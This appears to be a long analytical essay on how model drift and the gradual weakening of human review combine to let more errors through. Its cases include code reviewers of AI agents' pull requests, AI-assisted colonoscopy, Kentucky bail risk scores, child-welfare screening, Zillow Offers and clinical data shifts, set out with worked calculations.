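Checking a model's work is tedious when the work is usually right. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison quotes Johann Rehberger's warning that companies relax or skip human oversight of language models because "it worked last time", much as NASA did with its O-rings. Little evidence has shown that individual reviewers behave this way, and the largest recent study is about software.

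A coding agent is an AI program that writes code and submits it as a pull request, a proposed change to a project. A human reviewer can approve the request, ask for changes, or leave comments without a verdict. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied reviews of agents' pull requests in public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They selected the 400 reviewers who had each reviewed at least ten of these requests. The sample contained 11,429 reviews from about seven months of 2025. They ordered each reviewer's reviews from earliest to latest and divided them into tenths. The table compares the first and last tenths. Its "comments only" row is what remains after subtracting approvals and requests for changes.

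| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments only | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approval rose by 14.5 percentage points, though not in every tenth. Comparing the early and late halves of each reviewer's history gives a smaller rise, from 30.1% to 36.8%, because each half averages over much of the trend. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving, and 20% stayed the same.

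Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell by 22%, but the median time from opening a request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think the requests spent most of that time waiting in a backlog, but they could not measure how long reviewers spent reading.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approvals. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code deserved more trust. They may have had too much to review and settled for approval. Or they may have fallen into a habit of approving without looking closely. Yu and colleagues favor habit, mainly because of the fall in comments. They argue that reviewers who had only become more trusting would have approved more requests but inspected them as thoroughly as before. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote 0.48 fewer comments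 per review, while those whose rate was stable wrote about as many as before.

The drop in comments is weaker evidence than it looks, because people mostly comment on code when they object to something. A reviewer who inspects every line but finds less to criticize will also write less. Reviews that did not end in approval fell from 72.1% to 57.6% of the total. If approvals had no comments and the other reviews had as many as before, that shift alone would have reduced comments from 1.01 to 0.81 per review, close to the actual figure of 0.79. Some approvals do have comments, so the shift explains less of the drop than this calculation suggests.

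To find out whether reviewers were becoming more lenient in general, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written requests from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' requests and 37.8% of human-written ones. By June, the approval rate for human-written requests had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents' requests was about ten percentage points higher. The human figure for July was even lower, at 22.2%, but it comes from only 207 reviews.

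This comparison makes a general loss of standards unlikely. It helps less in distinguishing trust from habit, since either would raise approval of the agents' code alone. It also compares whole groups of reviews by month, and only 26 reviewers had enough data on agents' code in both periods to compare the same people over time. The fall in approval of human-written code is unexplained, though developers may have begun to give routine changes to agents and keep the contentious ones for themselves.

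### Two explanations for one approval rate

The study's main weakness is that the agents changed too. Yu and colleagues analyzed four agents separately, and all four received updates during 2025. The researchers did not measure the code's quality, and if it improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it.

Yu and colleagues tried to separate experience from the passage of time by fitting a statistical model to each reviewer's decisions, with both as predictors. Experience was associated with higher approval for 65% of reviewers, while a later date was associated with it for only 46%. But experience increases with time, and the median reviewer had done just 17 reviews, which is very little data for separating the two. They also found that the typical size of a request stayed the same, which makes it less likely that the agents were submitting easier work, although requests of the same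 size can differ in quality.

Reviewers who had dealt with more than one agent became more approving of Copilot, Devin and Codex by similar amounts, between 8.7 and 9.8 points. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewers changed rather than any one agent. The same pattern would appear if all three agents improved by similar amounts, which is plausible for products that competed in the same year.

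A little algebra shows how much the approval rate leaves open. Let q be the share of requests that are sound, a the share of sound requests that reviewers approve, and b the share of faulty requests that they approve. Then

approval rate = q · a + (1 − q) · b

The approval rate is a single number that depends on three unknowns. The next table uses invented values to show two ways of producing the observed rise from about 28% to about 42%.

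| | Early | Late, if the code improved | Late, if review weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that are sound (q) | 45% | 81% | 45% |
| Sound requests approved (a) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Faulty requests approved (b) | 10% | 10% | 36% |
| All requests approved | 28% | 42% | 42% |
| Faulty and approved, as a share of all requests | 5.5% | 1.9% | 20% |

The amount of faulty code passing review fell by almost two-thirds if the code improved, but more than tripled if review weakened. The approval rate is the same in both cases. So is the override rate (the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change), which many companies would track instead. The code may also have improved while review weakened. To find out, experts would have to recheck approved requests from early and late in the period without knowing which were which.

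Suppliers keep updating their models while people keep adapting to them, so most field data mix the effects of the two. An experiment could keep the model fixed, but a company that uses a commercial coding agent usually can't do so for long.

### Skill without the tool

Staff may also get worse at doing the job without the tool. A company might not notice while the tool works, and the model's accuracy figures don't measure staff skill. The loss matters when the tool is unavailable, or when it is wrong and a person has to recognize the mistake.

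*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reported what looked like such a loss. Four Polish centers introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 as part of a randomized trial, and afterwards the software was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each center after the software arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

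The measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous. It fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of six points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). When adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by about 31%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who regularly have help become less motivated and less focused when they work alone. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

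The study's design leaves room for other explanations. The trial randomly assigned days with and without the software, but the study compares two periods that were not randomized. On January 1, 2022, in the middle of the second period, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program. The centers then had more room for patients from their waiting lists, and diagnostic examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with the software on. Patients from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas than their age and sex would predict. Detection rates also fell the most at the centers where they had started highest, as one would expect if those early rates were partly luck.

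A loss of unaided skill also does not easily explain the results of examinations with the software on. In those, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 22.4% without the software in the same months and 28.4% before they had any software. The drop from 28.4% to 25.3% was not statistically significant after adjustment, but doctors with help still did no better than they once had alone. A change in the patients could explain this, because it would lower detection rates both with and without the software. Budzyń and colleagues instead suspect, from the same numbers, that exposure to AI had weakened the skills of doctors in the control groups of earlier randomized trials, and that those trials therefore exaggerated the software's benefit.

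In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians and listed seasonal variation as another possible cause.

Some doctors accept the result but dispute its meaning. In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation". If software reliably watches for polyps, a doctor may spend less effort scanning each frame and more exposing every part of the colon and deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the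 software is absent or misleading, and they recommend regular practice without the software. In a reply printed with the letter, the Polish researchers wrote that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to give a definitive answer.

The Norwegian trial is the best test so far of whether such an effect lasts. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. Each of the 13 doctors did one series of examinations before using the software, one with it and one after its removal. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% with the software and 27.2% afterwards. None of these changes was statistically significant. Among less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was no better or worse than their first. By the end, six doctors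 had got worse, five had improved and two had stayed the same.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were using the software on some days and working without it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Perhaps people relax while they expect help and recover once it is gone. If so, the Polish result reflects dependence more than lost skill, and the greatest risk would be on the occasional day when the software fails. But the Polish study counted adenomas confirmed in a laboratory, and the Norwegian study counted polyps measured by eye. The Norwegian trial also ran for more than three years, during which doctors could have improved or declined for other reasons.

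Training with AI tools may even improve the skills of people who are still learning. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with detection software later did better independent examinations than those who had trained without it, but they studied only six doctors, too few to settle the question. Overall, the evidence that AI tools erode clinical skill is suggestive and mostly comes from one study with a serious confounder.

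### Judges who went back to their own judgment

In the examples so far, people came to rely on a tool more, but judges in Kentucky came to rely on one less. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant may go home before trial and whether they must first put up money as bail. Kentucky required judges to use a risk score in these decisions that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. The requirement was meant to lead judges to release more low-risk people without requiring bail money.

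Megan Stevenson, a law professor at George Mason University, studied the change, and The Intercept (2020) summarized her results. In the months after the requirement took effect, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, and it rose more for defendants the tool rated low or moderate risk. Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways," and by the beginning of 2016 more than half of the increase had disappeared.

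The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* measured how closely judges followed the score. The release rate among low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%. It would have risen to 100% if judges had followed the recommendations in every case. These rates include people who paid bail to be released, so they don't conflict with Stevenson's figures. The median judge released only 37% of these defendants without monetary bail.

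Kentucky is an imperfect example of a constant model because the state switched to a different scoring tool in 2013. But when judges returned to their old practice, they changed how they used the scores, and a test of the scores' predictions would not have detected that. The scores could have been equally accurate in 2012 and 2015 while their influence on decisions was shrinking.

The contrast with the code reviewers fits Rasmussen's idea that pressure determines the direction of drift. A reviewer who rejects a pull request has to explain why and look at it again later, so approval is usually less work. A judge may face public criticism for following the score and releasing someone who then commits a serious crime, but will rarely hear about having set bail for a harmless defendant. *Roadblock to Reform* also blames judges' incentives and recommends changing how states select judges.

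The release figures do not establish who was right. Judges may have known things about defendants that the score left out, or they may have been protecting themselves. Either way, a county that justified its bail policy by the score's accuracy would have been relying on a score that affected fewer and fewer decisions. The Norwegian clinics may have had a milder form of disuse. Pedersen and colleagues suspect that some experienced doctors disliked the software and did not use it effectively. A clinic's records would show the software as switched on even if the doctor ignored it.

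### Small changes with sudden effects

Organizational drift appears gradual in approval rates and detection rates. Brian Pentland, Peng Liu, Waldemar Kremser and Thorvald Hærem simulated how it might also produce sudden change. Their 2020 simulation represents a digitized process, one that people carry out with software, as a network. Each point is a step, such as opening a file, and each link means one step can follow another. The simulation repeatedly adds and removes a few links, as happens when people find a shortcut or stop using an old route.

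One reason to expect trouble is that the number of routes through a process grows faster than the number of links. A procedure with five steps in a fixed order has one route. If clerks may also skip any of the three middle steps, but never two in a row, the three new links bring the total to five routes. In a procedure with twelve steps, ten such links bring it to 144. This example is much simpler than the simulation, but it shows why an auditor who could once follow every route through the claims desk may soon be unable to.

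In the simulation, small changes can bring a process to a critical state, in which the next small change may have a very large effect. The usual comparison is a pile of sand, where most new grains do nothing but one sets off a landslide. Benbya, Nan and colleagues, in *Complexity and Information Systems Research in the Emerging Digital World*, describe the result as a burst of complexity, after which the dominant way of working looks very different from the original. The burst doesn't need an outside cause. The simulated processes were prone to these bursts if the software adapted to what people did, but not if its programming was deterministic.

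In a later interpretation, Pentland, Liu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Can Small Variations Accumulate into Big Changes?* that a large change requires forgetting as well as accumulation. If people only add new ways of working, the variations pile up "like dirty laundry", but the old way remains available. Once people also forget, they can lose the ability to work in a way they used to. For example, the claims desk may have an official fallback for days when the model is down, in which clerks telephone the garage and judge the estimate themselves. If nobody does this for two years, the telephone numbers go out of date and the newer clerks never learn what to ask. The desk can then no longer carry out the fallback, even though it is still in the written procedure.

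Under the simulation's assumptions, small changes are enough to produce a sudden one. The simulation doesn't establish how often real organizations behave this way, and the existing field evidence covers only gradual change. *Theorizing Process Dynamics with Directed Graphs* used a similar network method on two years of computer records from four dermatology clinics and found changes in how the clinics worked that their medical staff had not noticed.

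## How the two kinds of drift multiply

A model error on the claims desk costs the insurer money only if the staff miss it. Model drift can change how many errors the model makes, and organizational drift can change what share of them the staff miss. When both rise, the increases multiply.

Suppose the model handles N claims and gets a share e of them wrong, which makes N · e errors. Reviewers correct a share c of those errors and miss the rest, 1 − c. The number that gets through is N · e · (1 − c), and dividing by N gives the missed-error rate:

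r = e(1 − c)

The formula leaves out cases where a reviewer changes a correct output to a wrong one. The table applies the formula to 1,000 outputs, using invented numbers.

| | Wrong outputs | Catch rate | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 40 | 80% | 8 |
| Model's errors double | 80 | 80% | 16 |
| Catch rate halves | 40 | 40% | 24 |
| Both | 80 | 40% | 48 |

Model drift alone adds 8 missed errors to the original 8, and organizational drift alone adds 16, so the missed errors would total 32 if the two effects simply added. With both kinds of drift, reviewers miss 48 errors, six times as many as at launch, although they still correct 32 outputs, the same number as at launch. The other 16 missed errors are ones that the original model would not have made and that the original reviewers would have caught.

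An engineer who knows that the model's errors have doubled, but assumes that reviewers still catch 80% of them, will expect 16 missed errors. An auditor who knows that reviewers now catch a smaller share of errors, but takes the model's error rate from its launch test, will expect 24. Each has measured one kind of drift correctly, but because both kinds have occurred, the true number is at least twice what either expects.

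The catch rate halved in this example, but the share of errors that reviewers miss tripled, from 20% to 60%. Small declines therefore matter most where review was good to begin with. If the catch rate falls from 95% to 90%, twice as many errors get through, whereas a fall from 40% to 20% lets through only a third more. The first decline would also be very hard to notice, because out of 40 errors, reviewers would catch 36 instead of 38.

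Because the two kinds of drift multiply, the value of repairing one depends on the state of the other. Restoring the model while review stays weak cuts missed errors from 48 to 24. The same repair would cut missed errors by only 8 if reviewers were still catching 80%. Restoring review while the model stays poor cuts missed errors from 48 to 16, so a company that can make only one repair would do better in this example to restore review.

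### When errors and checks affect each other

The table assumes that e and c move independently, but people may check harder when they see more errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites experiments in which people relied less on an algorithm after watching it repeat a mistake. If reviewers respond to the doubled errors by raising their catch rate from 80% to 90%, they miss 10% of 80, which is 8, the same as at launch. r stays constant only if the share they miss falls by the same factor as the model's errors rise. A fourfold increase in errors would require a catch rate of 95%, and a tenfold increase would require 98%. Reviewers can probably reach 90% more easily than 98%.

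A long period with few errors can make reviewers less careful. Suppose the model improves until only 10 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, and the reviewers, who rarely find anything, let their catch rate slip to 40%. Six errors now get through, fewer than at launch, so the lighter checking seems harmless. If the model's errors then return to 40 per 1,000 and the catch rate stays at 40%, 24 get through. With 80 errors, that number rises to 48.

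The catch rate c can also fall even if reviewers don't change how they work, because it is an average over different kinds of error. If the model keeps its original 40 errors, of which reviewers catch 80%, and drift adds 40 of an unfamiliar kind, of which they catch 30%, they miss 8 of the first and 28 of the second. The overall catch rate drops to 55%, and 36 errors get through instead of the 16 in the table. The players in Bansal and colleagues' game faced a similar problem when an update moved the assistant's mistakes to objects on which they had learned to trust it. For the same reason, more errors get through than the simple formula predicts if the new ones are on the kind of claim that clerks have stopped checking.

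### Screeners who corrected a faulty score

A fault in a child-welfare tool let De-Arteaga and colleagues study how experienced staff treat a model that is wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect need investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that condenses hundreds of items from public records into a risk score from 1 to 20. If a child received a score of 18 or higher for the risk of later being removed from home, the tool marked the case for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

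For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool showed scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done up to the end of 2017. The workers had not simply ignored the tool. Among cases whose correct score was high enough for the mandatory label, they sent 58% for investigation before the tool arrived and 71% afterwards.

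The workers also departed from the tool more often when it was wrong. They investigated 66% of all cases that carried the mandatory label, but 57% of those that carried it by mistake. The difference was larger for scores that were too low. When the tool displayed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the cases in which the correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The investigations largely supported their decisions. In that range, social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families. Workers investigated about the same share of the cases that should have had the mandatory label whatever score they saw, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

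The workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, where a clear difference appeared only in the highest range. The 57% is not an error rate, because most displayed scores were close to the correct ones, so a wrongly labeled case could still be worrying. Workers also had to consider the call itself and any recent investigation. The recalculated scores are an imperfect standard because some differed as a result of changes to the records after the call, such as when the county identified a different person as the perpetrator. A few may therefore include information that came only from the investigation, which would make the workers look more perceptive than they were.

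De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the workers did so well. The workers heard the call, and they had the access and time to check the county's records, which still held the correct figures when the tool had used zeros. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the raw records. They also had the authority to disagree with the tool, though they needed a supervisor's approval in the mandatory cases. The study could not vary any of these conditions, so the explanation rests on the researchers' analysis and their discussions with county staff. The researchers leave open whether workers hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

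Organizational drift can remove each of these conditions without anyone deciding to weaken review. The insurer's clerks now settle claims from the summary screen and no longer use a second source of information. A backlog takes away the time for review, and De-Arteaga and colleagues list time pressure among the factors that make people over-rely on automated advice. Staff turnover gradually replaces people who once worked without the model. A desk that could have handled a doubling of errors in its first year may be unable to do so in its fifth.

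### A desk that can review 200 cases a day

Even willing and skilled reviewers have only so many hours. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model the problem mathematically as a queue. Cases arrive at random, and a model gives each one a risk score, s. The organization either lets the model decide the case or escalates it, meaning that it sends the case to a team of human reviewers. In simplified notation, the cheapest policy is to escalate a case if

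A(s, θ) ≥ h + D(q, θ)

A is the expected cost of an error if the model decides. It rises with the risk score and with θ, how badly the model has drifted. A human review costs h, and D is the cost of the delay that one more case causes for the cases behind it. D rises with q, the number of cases already with the reviewers.

Backlog and drift have opposite effects on the threshold for escalation. A longer backlog raises D, so the organization should escalate fewer cases and keep its reviewers for the riskiest ones. Drift raises A, because the model is now more likely to be wrong about a case with the same score, so the organization should escalate more. But drift that is likely to last also raises D, because it means a longer queue later. Wang and Rachev's proof that drift calls for more escalation therefore assumes that drift raises the harm from errors by at least as much as the harm from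 delay. They expect this to hold in fields such as fraud and health care, where a missed error does far more harm than a wait.

They then add a safety limit, a maximum expected cost of errors among the cases that the model decides alone. In an invented example, a desk can review 200 cases a day. While the model is stable, staying within the safety limit requires 160 reviews a day. After the model drifts, it requires 300, so the backlog grows by 100 cases a day. If the company repairs the model after ten working days, 1,000 cases are waiting, which is five days' work at full capacity. But new cases again take up 160 reviews a day, so the desk clears only 40 old cases a day and needs another 25 working days to catch up.

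Whether the desk can cope in the long run depends on how often the model drifts. If p is the share of time the model spends in the drifted state, the average daily need is

160(1 − p) + 300p = 160 + 140p

This stays below 200 only if p is less than 2/7, or about 29%. Above that, either the queue grows without end or the model decides cases that its safety limit reserves for people. Wang and Rachev prove that no policy avoids both once the average need for review exceeds capacity. Adjusting the threshold only trades one problem for the other, so the organization has to hire reviewers or turn cases away.

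Reviewers can also handle more cases by spending less time on each, which Wang and Rachev's model excludes by assuming that reviewers are perfect. If five clerks each work eight hours and review 40 cases, they have 12 minutes per case. At 60 cases each, they have 8 minutes. The company's records would then show that a person reviewed all 300 cases without delay, but the catch rate, which few companies measure, may have fallen. Wang and Rachev mention tired reviewers as a subject for future work, but this is the most important omission for combined drift, because the pressure from a worse machine-learning model directly affects the catch rate, c.

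*Queue & AI* (2026) uses a related model to show how a desk can come to depend on light review. A queue stays stable only if the human attention that incoming tasks need on average is less than the staff can give. Suppose the same five clerks have 2,400 minutes a day between them to handle 300 claims. At 12 minutes each without a model, the claims would take 3,600 minutes. If checking a model's recommendation takes 6 minutes, the desk can keep up as long as more than two-thirds of the claims go through the model. If drift then calls for more careful checks of 8 minutes, putting every claim through the model would take all 2,400 minutes, and the queue would still grow because there would be no slack for busy hours. The desk would then have too few people either to check the model properly or to return to manual work.

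Wang and Rachev tested their policy in a simulation of content moderation, so none of this comes from field data. In the simulation, ten posts arrived each minute, and five reviewers could each handle 1.2 posts a minute. That makes a total capacity of 6 posts a minute, though the paper gives 7.5. A policy that responded only to the backlog let through severe errors at a rate of 4.65%. Responding to drift as well lowered the rate to 2.54%, but the queue was slightly longer and the total cost fell by only 3.5%.

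The paper's headline result, a 55% saving over a fixed threshold, is less convincing. The fixed threshold left the five reviewers almost idle, with an average of 0.22 posts between them, and a better one would surely have used them more. Simulated drift also lasted only five minutes on average, whereas a real model may stay degraded for weeks. The better policy also depends on somebody knowing that the model has drifted. Wang and Rachev compare the backlog-only policy to an operations team that manages its queue well but has no link to the engineers' monitoring, which is the usual arrangement on the insurer's desk.

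### Zillow Offers

In 2021 the American property website Zillow closed Zillow Offers, a business that bought houses directly from their owners, repaired them and resold them. A model's forecasts had gone wrong while, according to employees, the company overrode the people who checked them. The business aimed to earn its money from fees and to come within two percentage points of breaking even on each house, so it had little room for pricing errors in either direction.

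An offer usually began with the Zestimate, Zillow's automated estimate of a home's value. According to the investors' *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), pricing experts then adjusted the figure, other models forecast how long the house would take to sell and at what price, and a team inspected it for repairs. Parker and Putzier (2021) wrote in the Wall Street Journal report *What Went Wrong With Zillow?* that Zillow had more than 100 pricing analysts. The analysts compared the algorithm's prices with recent sales of similar homes. This reduced the risk of overpaying but made it harder to buy many houses quickly and cheaply.

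In May 2021, Zillow told investors that it had bought fewer houses than planned while it refined its models to catch up with fast-rising prices. It had earned 5.49% per house before interest, well above its two-point target. In June it announced a new version of the Zestimate, based on a neural network, and expected the number of homes eligible for an automatic initial offer to grow by 30%. In October it stopped buying houses, blaming a repair backlog and a labor shortage. Two weeks later it closed the home-buying business, and its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". According to company figures reported by Michigan Public (2021), the program lost about $304 million in the third quarter, when Zillow bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032.

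Current and former employees told reporters Parker and Putzier about Project Ketchup, a plan to catch up with a larger competitor, Opendoor, by offering more than the algorithm and the analysts thought a house was worth. The company had changed its system to automatically raise the analysts' suggested prices, with one add-on of up to 7%. This routinely overrode the judgment of the analysts, whose job was to confirm prices. When some employees objected in meetings and on the company's internal chat, managers mostly left their concerns unaddressed or told them that the model was working as intended. Fortune (2022) put more of the blame on the algorithm, which it said was struggling to make accurate predictions by the spring of 2021. Employees quoted by Business Insider blamed overconfident managers more than the software.

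Shareholders sued Zillow over what it had told them about its pricing. They alleged that the automatic initial offers Zillow introduced in February 2021 had removed the pricing expert from that step, and that from about June to August the company had raised its offers by an average of 4% to 8% in all its markets. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington summarized these allegations in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022). It had to treat them as true in deciding whether the case could continue, so its summary is not a finding of fact. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal on October 5, 2026, according to the docket for *Zillow Group, Inc. v. Jaeger* (2026). Later that month, Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*). If the district court approves the settlement, the allegations will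 not be tested at trial.

In all three accounts the forecasts were wrong, but the errors changed direction during the year. In the spring the forecasts were too low, so Zillow missed out on purchases but made a large profit on the houses it did buy. By the summer it was paying too much, just as price growth was slowing. If employees and investors are right about the add-ons, Zillow had introduced them to correct for low forecasts and kept applying them after the forecasts were no longer too low. Analysts who compared each house with recent sales might have noticed, but the add-on came after their step, so if an analyst cut an offer by 5%, the system could reverse the cut.

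For a single house, a forecast error and an add-on roughly add up, so a forecast that is 4% too high and an add-on of 6% produce an offer about 10% too high. The losses multiplied because sellers are also more likely to accept a higher offer. Zillow bought 1,856 houses in the first quarter of 2021, more than 3,800 in the second and 9,680 in the third. If the average loss per house had doubled while purchases rose fivefold, the total loss would have grown tenfold.

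Sellers made this worse because, as a commentary on GeekWire pointed out, they tend to reject offers that are too low and accept offers that are too high. Suppose a company makes 100 offers, half of them 5% too low and half 5% too high, so that the model is right on average. If sellers accept 5 of the low offers and 15 of the high ones, the company overpays by an average of 2.5% on the 20 houses it buys. A test of the model on past sales would not include this effect, which is one reason to have a person look at each offer.

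Zillow is an imperfect example of organizational drift because managers seem to have chosen the add-ons deliberately, within a few months, and gave the plan a name. But the pressure behind the plan was the kind Rasmussen described, and the analysts' checks apparently lost their effect while the analysts were still doing them. Zillow's trouble finding contractors also contributed, because houses lost value while they waited for repairs. Competitors faced the same market, but an analysis of Phoenix sales cited by Parker and Putzier found that they had started to cut their prices and purchases by September, while Zillow was still paying $65,000 more than the median home price.

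Outsiders can't tell how much of the loss came from the forecasts and how much from the add-ons. The add-ons began as a correction for low forecasts, and some of them may have brought an offer closer to the right price. So although Barton expected to resell the remaining houses at a loss of 5% to 7%, about the size of the alleged add-ons, the add-ons may not have caused most of the loss. Separating the two effects would require the model's original price for each house, the analyst's price, the final offer and the eventual sale price.

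## How each kind of drift causes the other

Errors would multiply even if model drift and organizational drift were unrelated, but one often causes the other. At Zillow, for example, managers reportedly introduced the add-ons after a spring of low forecasts, so a fault in the model helped change how the company worked. Conversely, when people change how they work, they can alter a model's inputs, the outcomes it predicts, and the examples it later learns from.

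### New records, tests and machines

In 2008, the intensive care units of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston switched record systems from CareVue to MetaVision. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) tested how the switch would have affected models that use data from a patient's first 24 hours to predict death in intensive care. The study used records of 21,877 stays between 2001 and 2012.

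Each system had its own code for every measurement. Heart rate was item 211 in CareVue and item 220045 in MetaVision. After the switch, nurses still recorded heart rates, but the readings went into a column that the model had never learned to use, and the old column was empty.

The researchers measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a random patient who died a higher risk score than a random survivor. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. For a random forest, a common type of model, the AUROC dropped by 0.29, enough to lower a good score of 0.85 to 0.56. Yearly retraining on all earlier records helped little. Most models did not recover quickly, and the one that began to recover needed about two years of data from the new system.

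When experts grouped the 181 codes into 68 clinical categories, so that both codes for heart rate fell into the same category, the drop was only 0.06. Most of the loss therefore came from the new codes, not from changes in patients or their treatment. The study shows how badly such a switch could damage a live tool, but it isn't evidence of actual harm because no hospital was using these models on patients.

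Probably nobody considered the effect on prediction models when choosing the new record system. A new coding standard can do similar damage. In October 2015, American hospitals moved from ICD-9 to ICD-10, a new edition of the standard list of diagnosis codes. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* tracked a model trained to predict heart failure and stroke on data up to the end of 2013. Its AUROC declined gradually at first, then fell rapidly between October and December 2015. Hospitals can use diagnosis codes to record both a patient's history and later outcomes, so a new list may change X and the recorded Y together.

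Doctors also change the data when they order fewer tests. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) examines a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. At one hospital, doctors began ordering fewer BNP tests, which help to diagnose heart failure, and fewer D-dimer tests, which help to rule out blood clots. The researchers detected a data shift after each change, and the model's AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. When two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of a third blood test, troponin, the researchers detected no shift.

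Doctors usually order a D-dimer test because they suspect a clot, so the model can learn something even from a missing result. The meaning of a missing result depends on how readily doctors order the test. For this reason, *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026), a review of clinical prediction, describes disease, treatment decisions and the timing of measurements as a closed loop.

Equipment updates can shift a model's inputs too. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) ran a breast-screening model on past mammograms. After a software upgrade on the mammography machines, the share of women whom the model would have recalled for further tests roughly tripled, so each software version needed its own threshold. Overall, the threshold fixed in advance was unsuitable because it would have recalled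 48.3% of women, compared with 5.0% for the screening service itself. Recalibration lowered the model's rate to 13.0%.

Extending a model to new cases can raise its share of false alerts, as happened at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. A model in live use there estimates the risk that a patient will consider or attempt suicide within 30 days. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, tracked how many flagged patients staff would have to assess to find one true case. The monthly median was 19 in the first year. In February 2021 the center began to apply the model to a much broader group of patients, and the median rose to 136. Among the original group it stayed at about 22, so the model had hardly deteriorated. Staff who find one true case in 136 alerts may well check each alert less carefully than staff who find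 one in 19, in which case the change in data caused by the wider use would have changed how staff work.

### Predictions that change their own outcomes

Once people act on a model's output, the model helps cause the data it receives. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) distinguishes such internal causes from external ones, like an aging population. Some people deliberately adapt to the model. In one of the paper's examples, a patient exaggerates their symptoms to get the extra care that high-risk patients receive after leaving hospital.

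Performativity is the effect of a model's predictions on the outcomes it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write θ for the numbers a model has learned and D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when an organization acts on that model. Ordinary machine learning assumes a single fixed distribution, D. If Z is a case together with its outcome, and ℓ(Z; θ) is the penalty for the model's error on it, the model's performative risk is its average penalty in use:

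PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Changing the model changes both its predictions and the data used to judge them. In the paper's main example, a bank charges more interest to applicants with a high predicted risk of default, and the higher payments make default more likely.

A small calculation, adapted from another example in the paper, shows what happens when the bank retrains its model. For a group of risky borrowers, the model predicts a default rate of ½ + θ, while the actual rate is

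default rate = ½ + μ + εθ

Here μ is the part of the group's extra risk that exists without the model, and ε is the strength of the model's effect. If both are 0.2 and the bank charges everyone the same interest, 70% of this group default. A model trained on this predicts 70%, so the bank raises the group's interest, and 74% default. After retraining, the model predicts 74%, and 74.8% default. The process settles at θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, where the model predicts 75% and 75% default.

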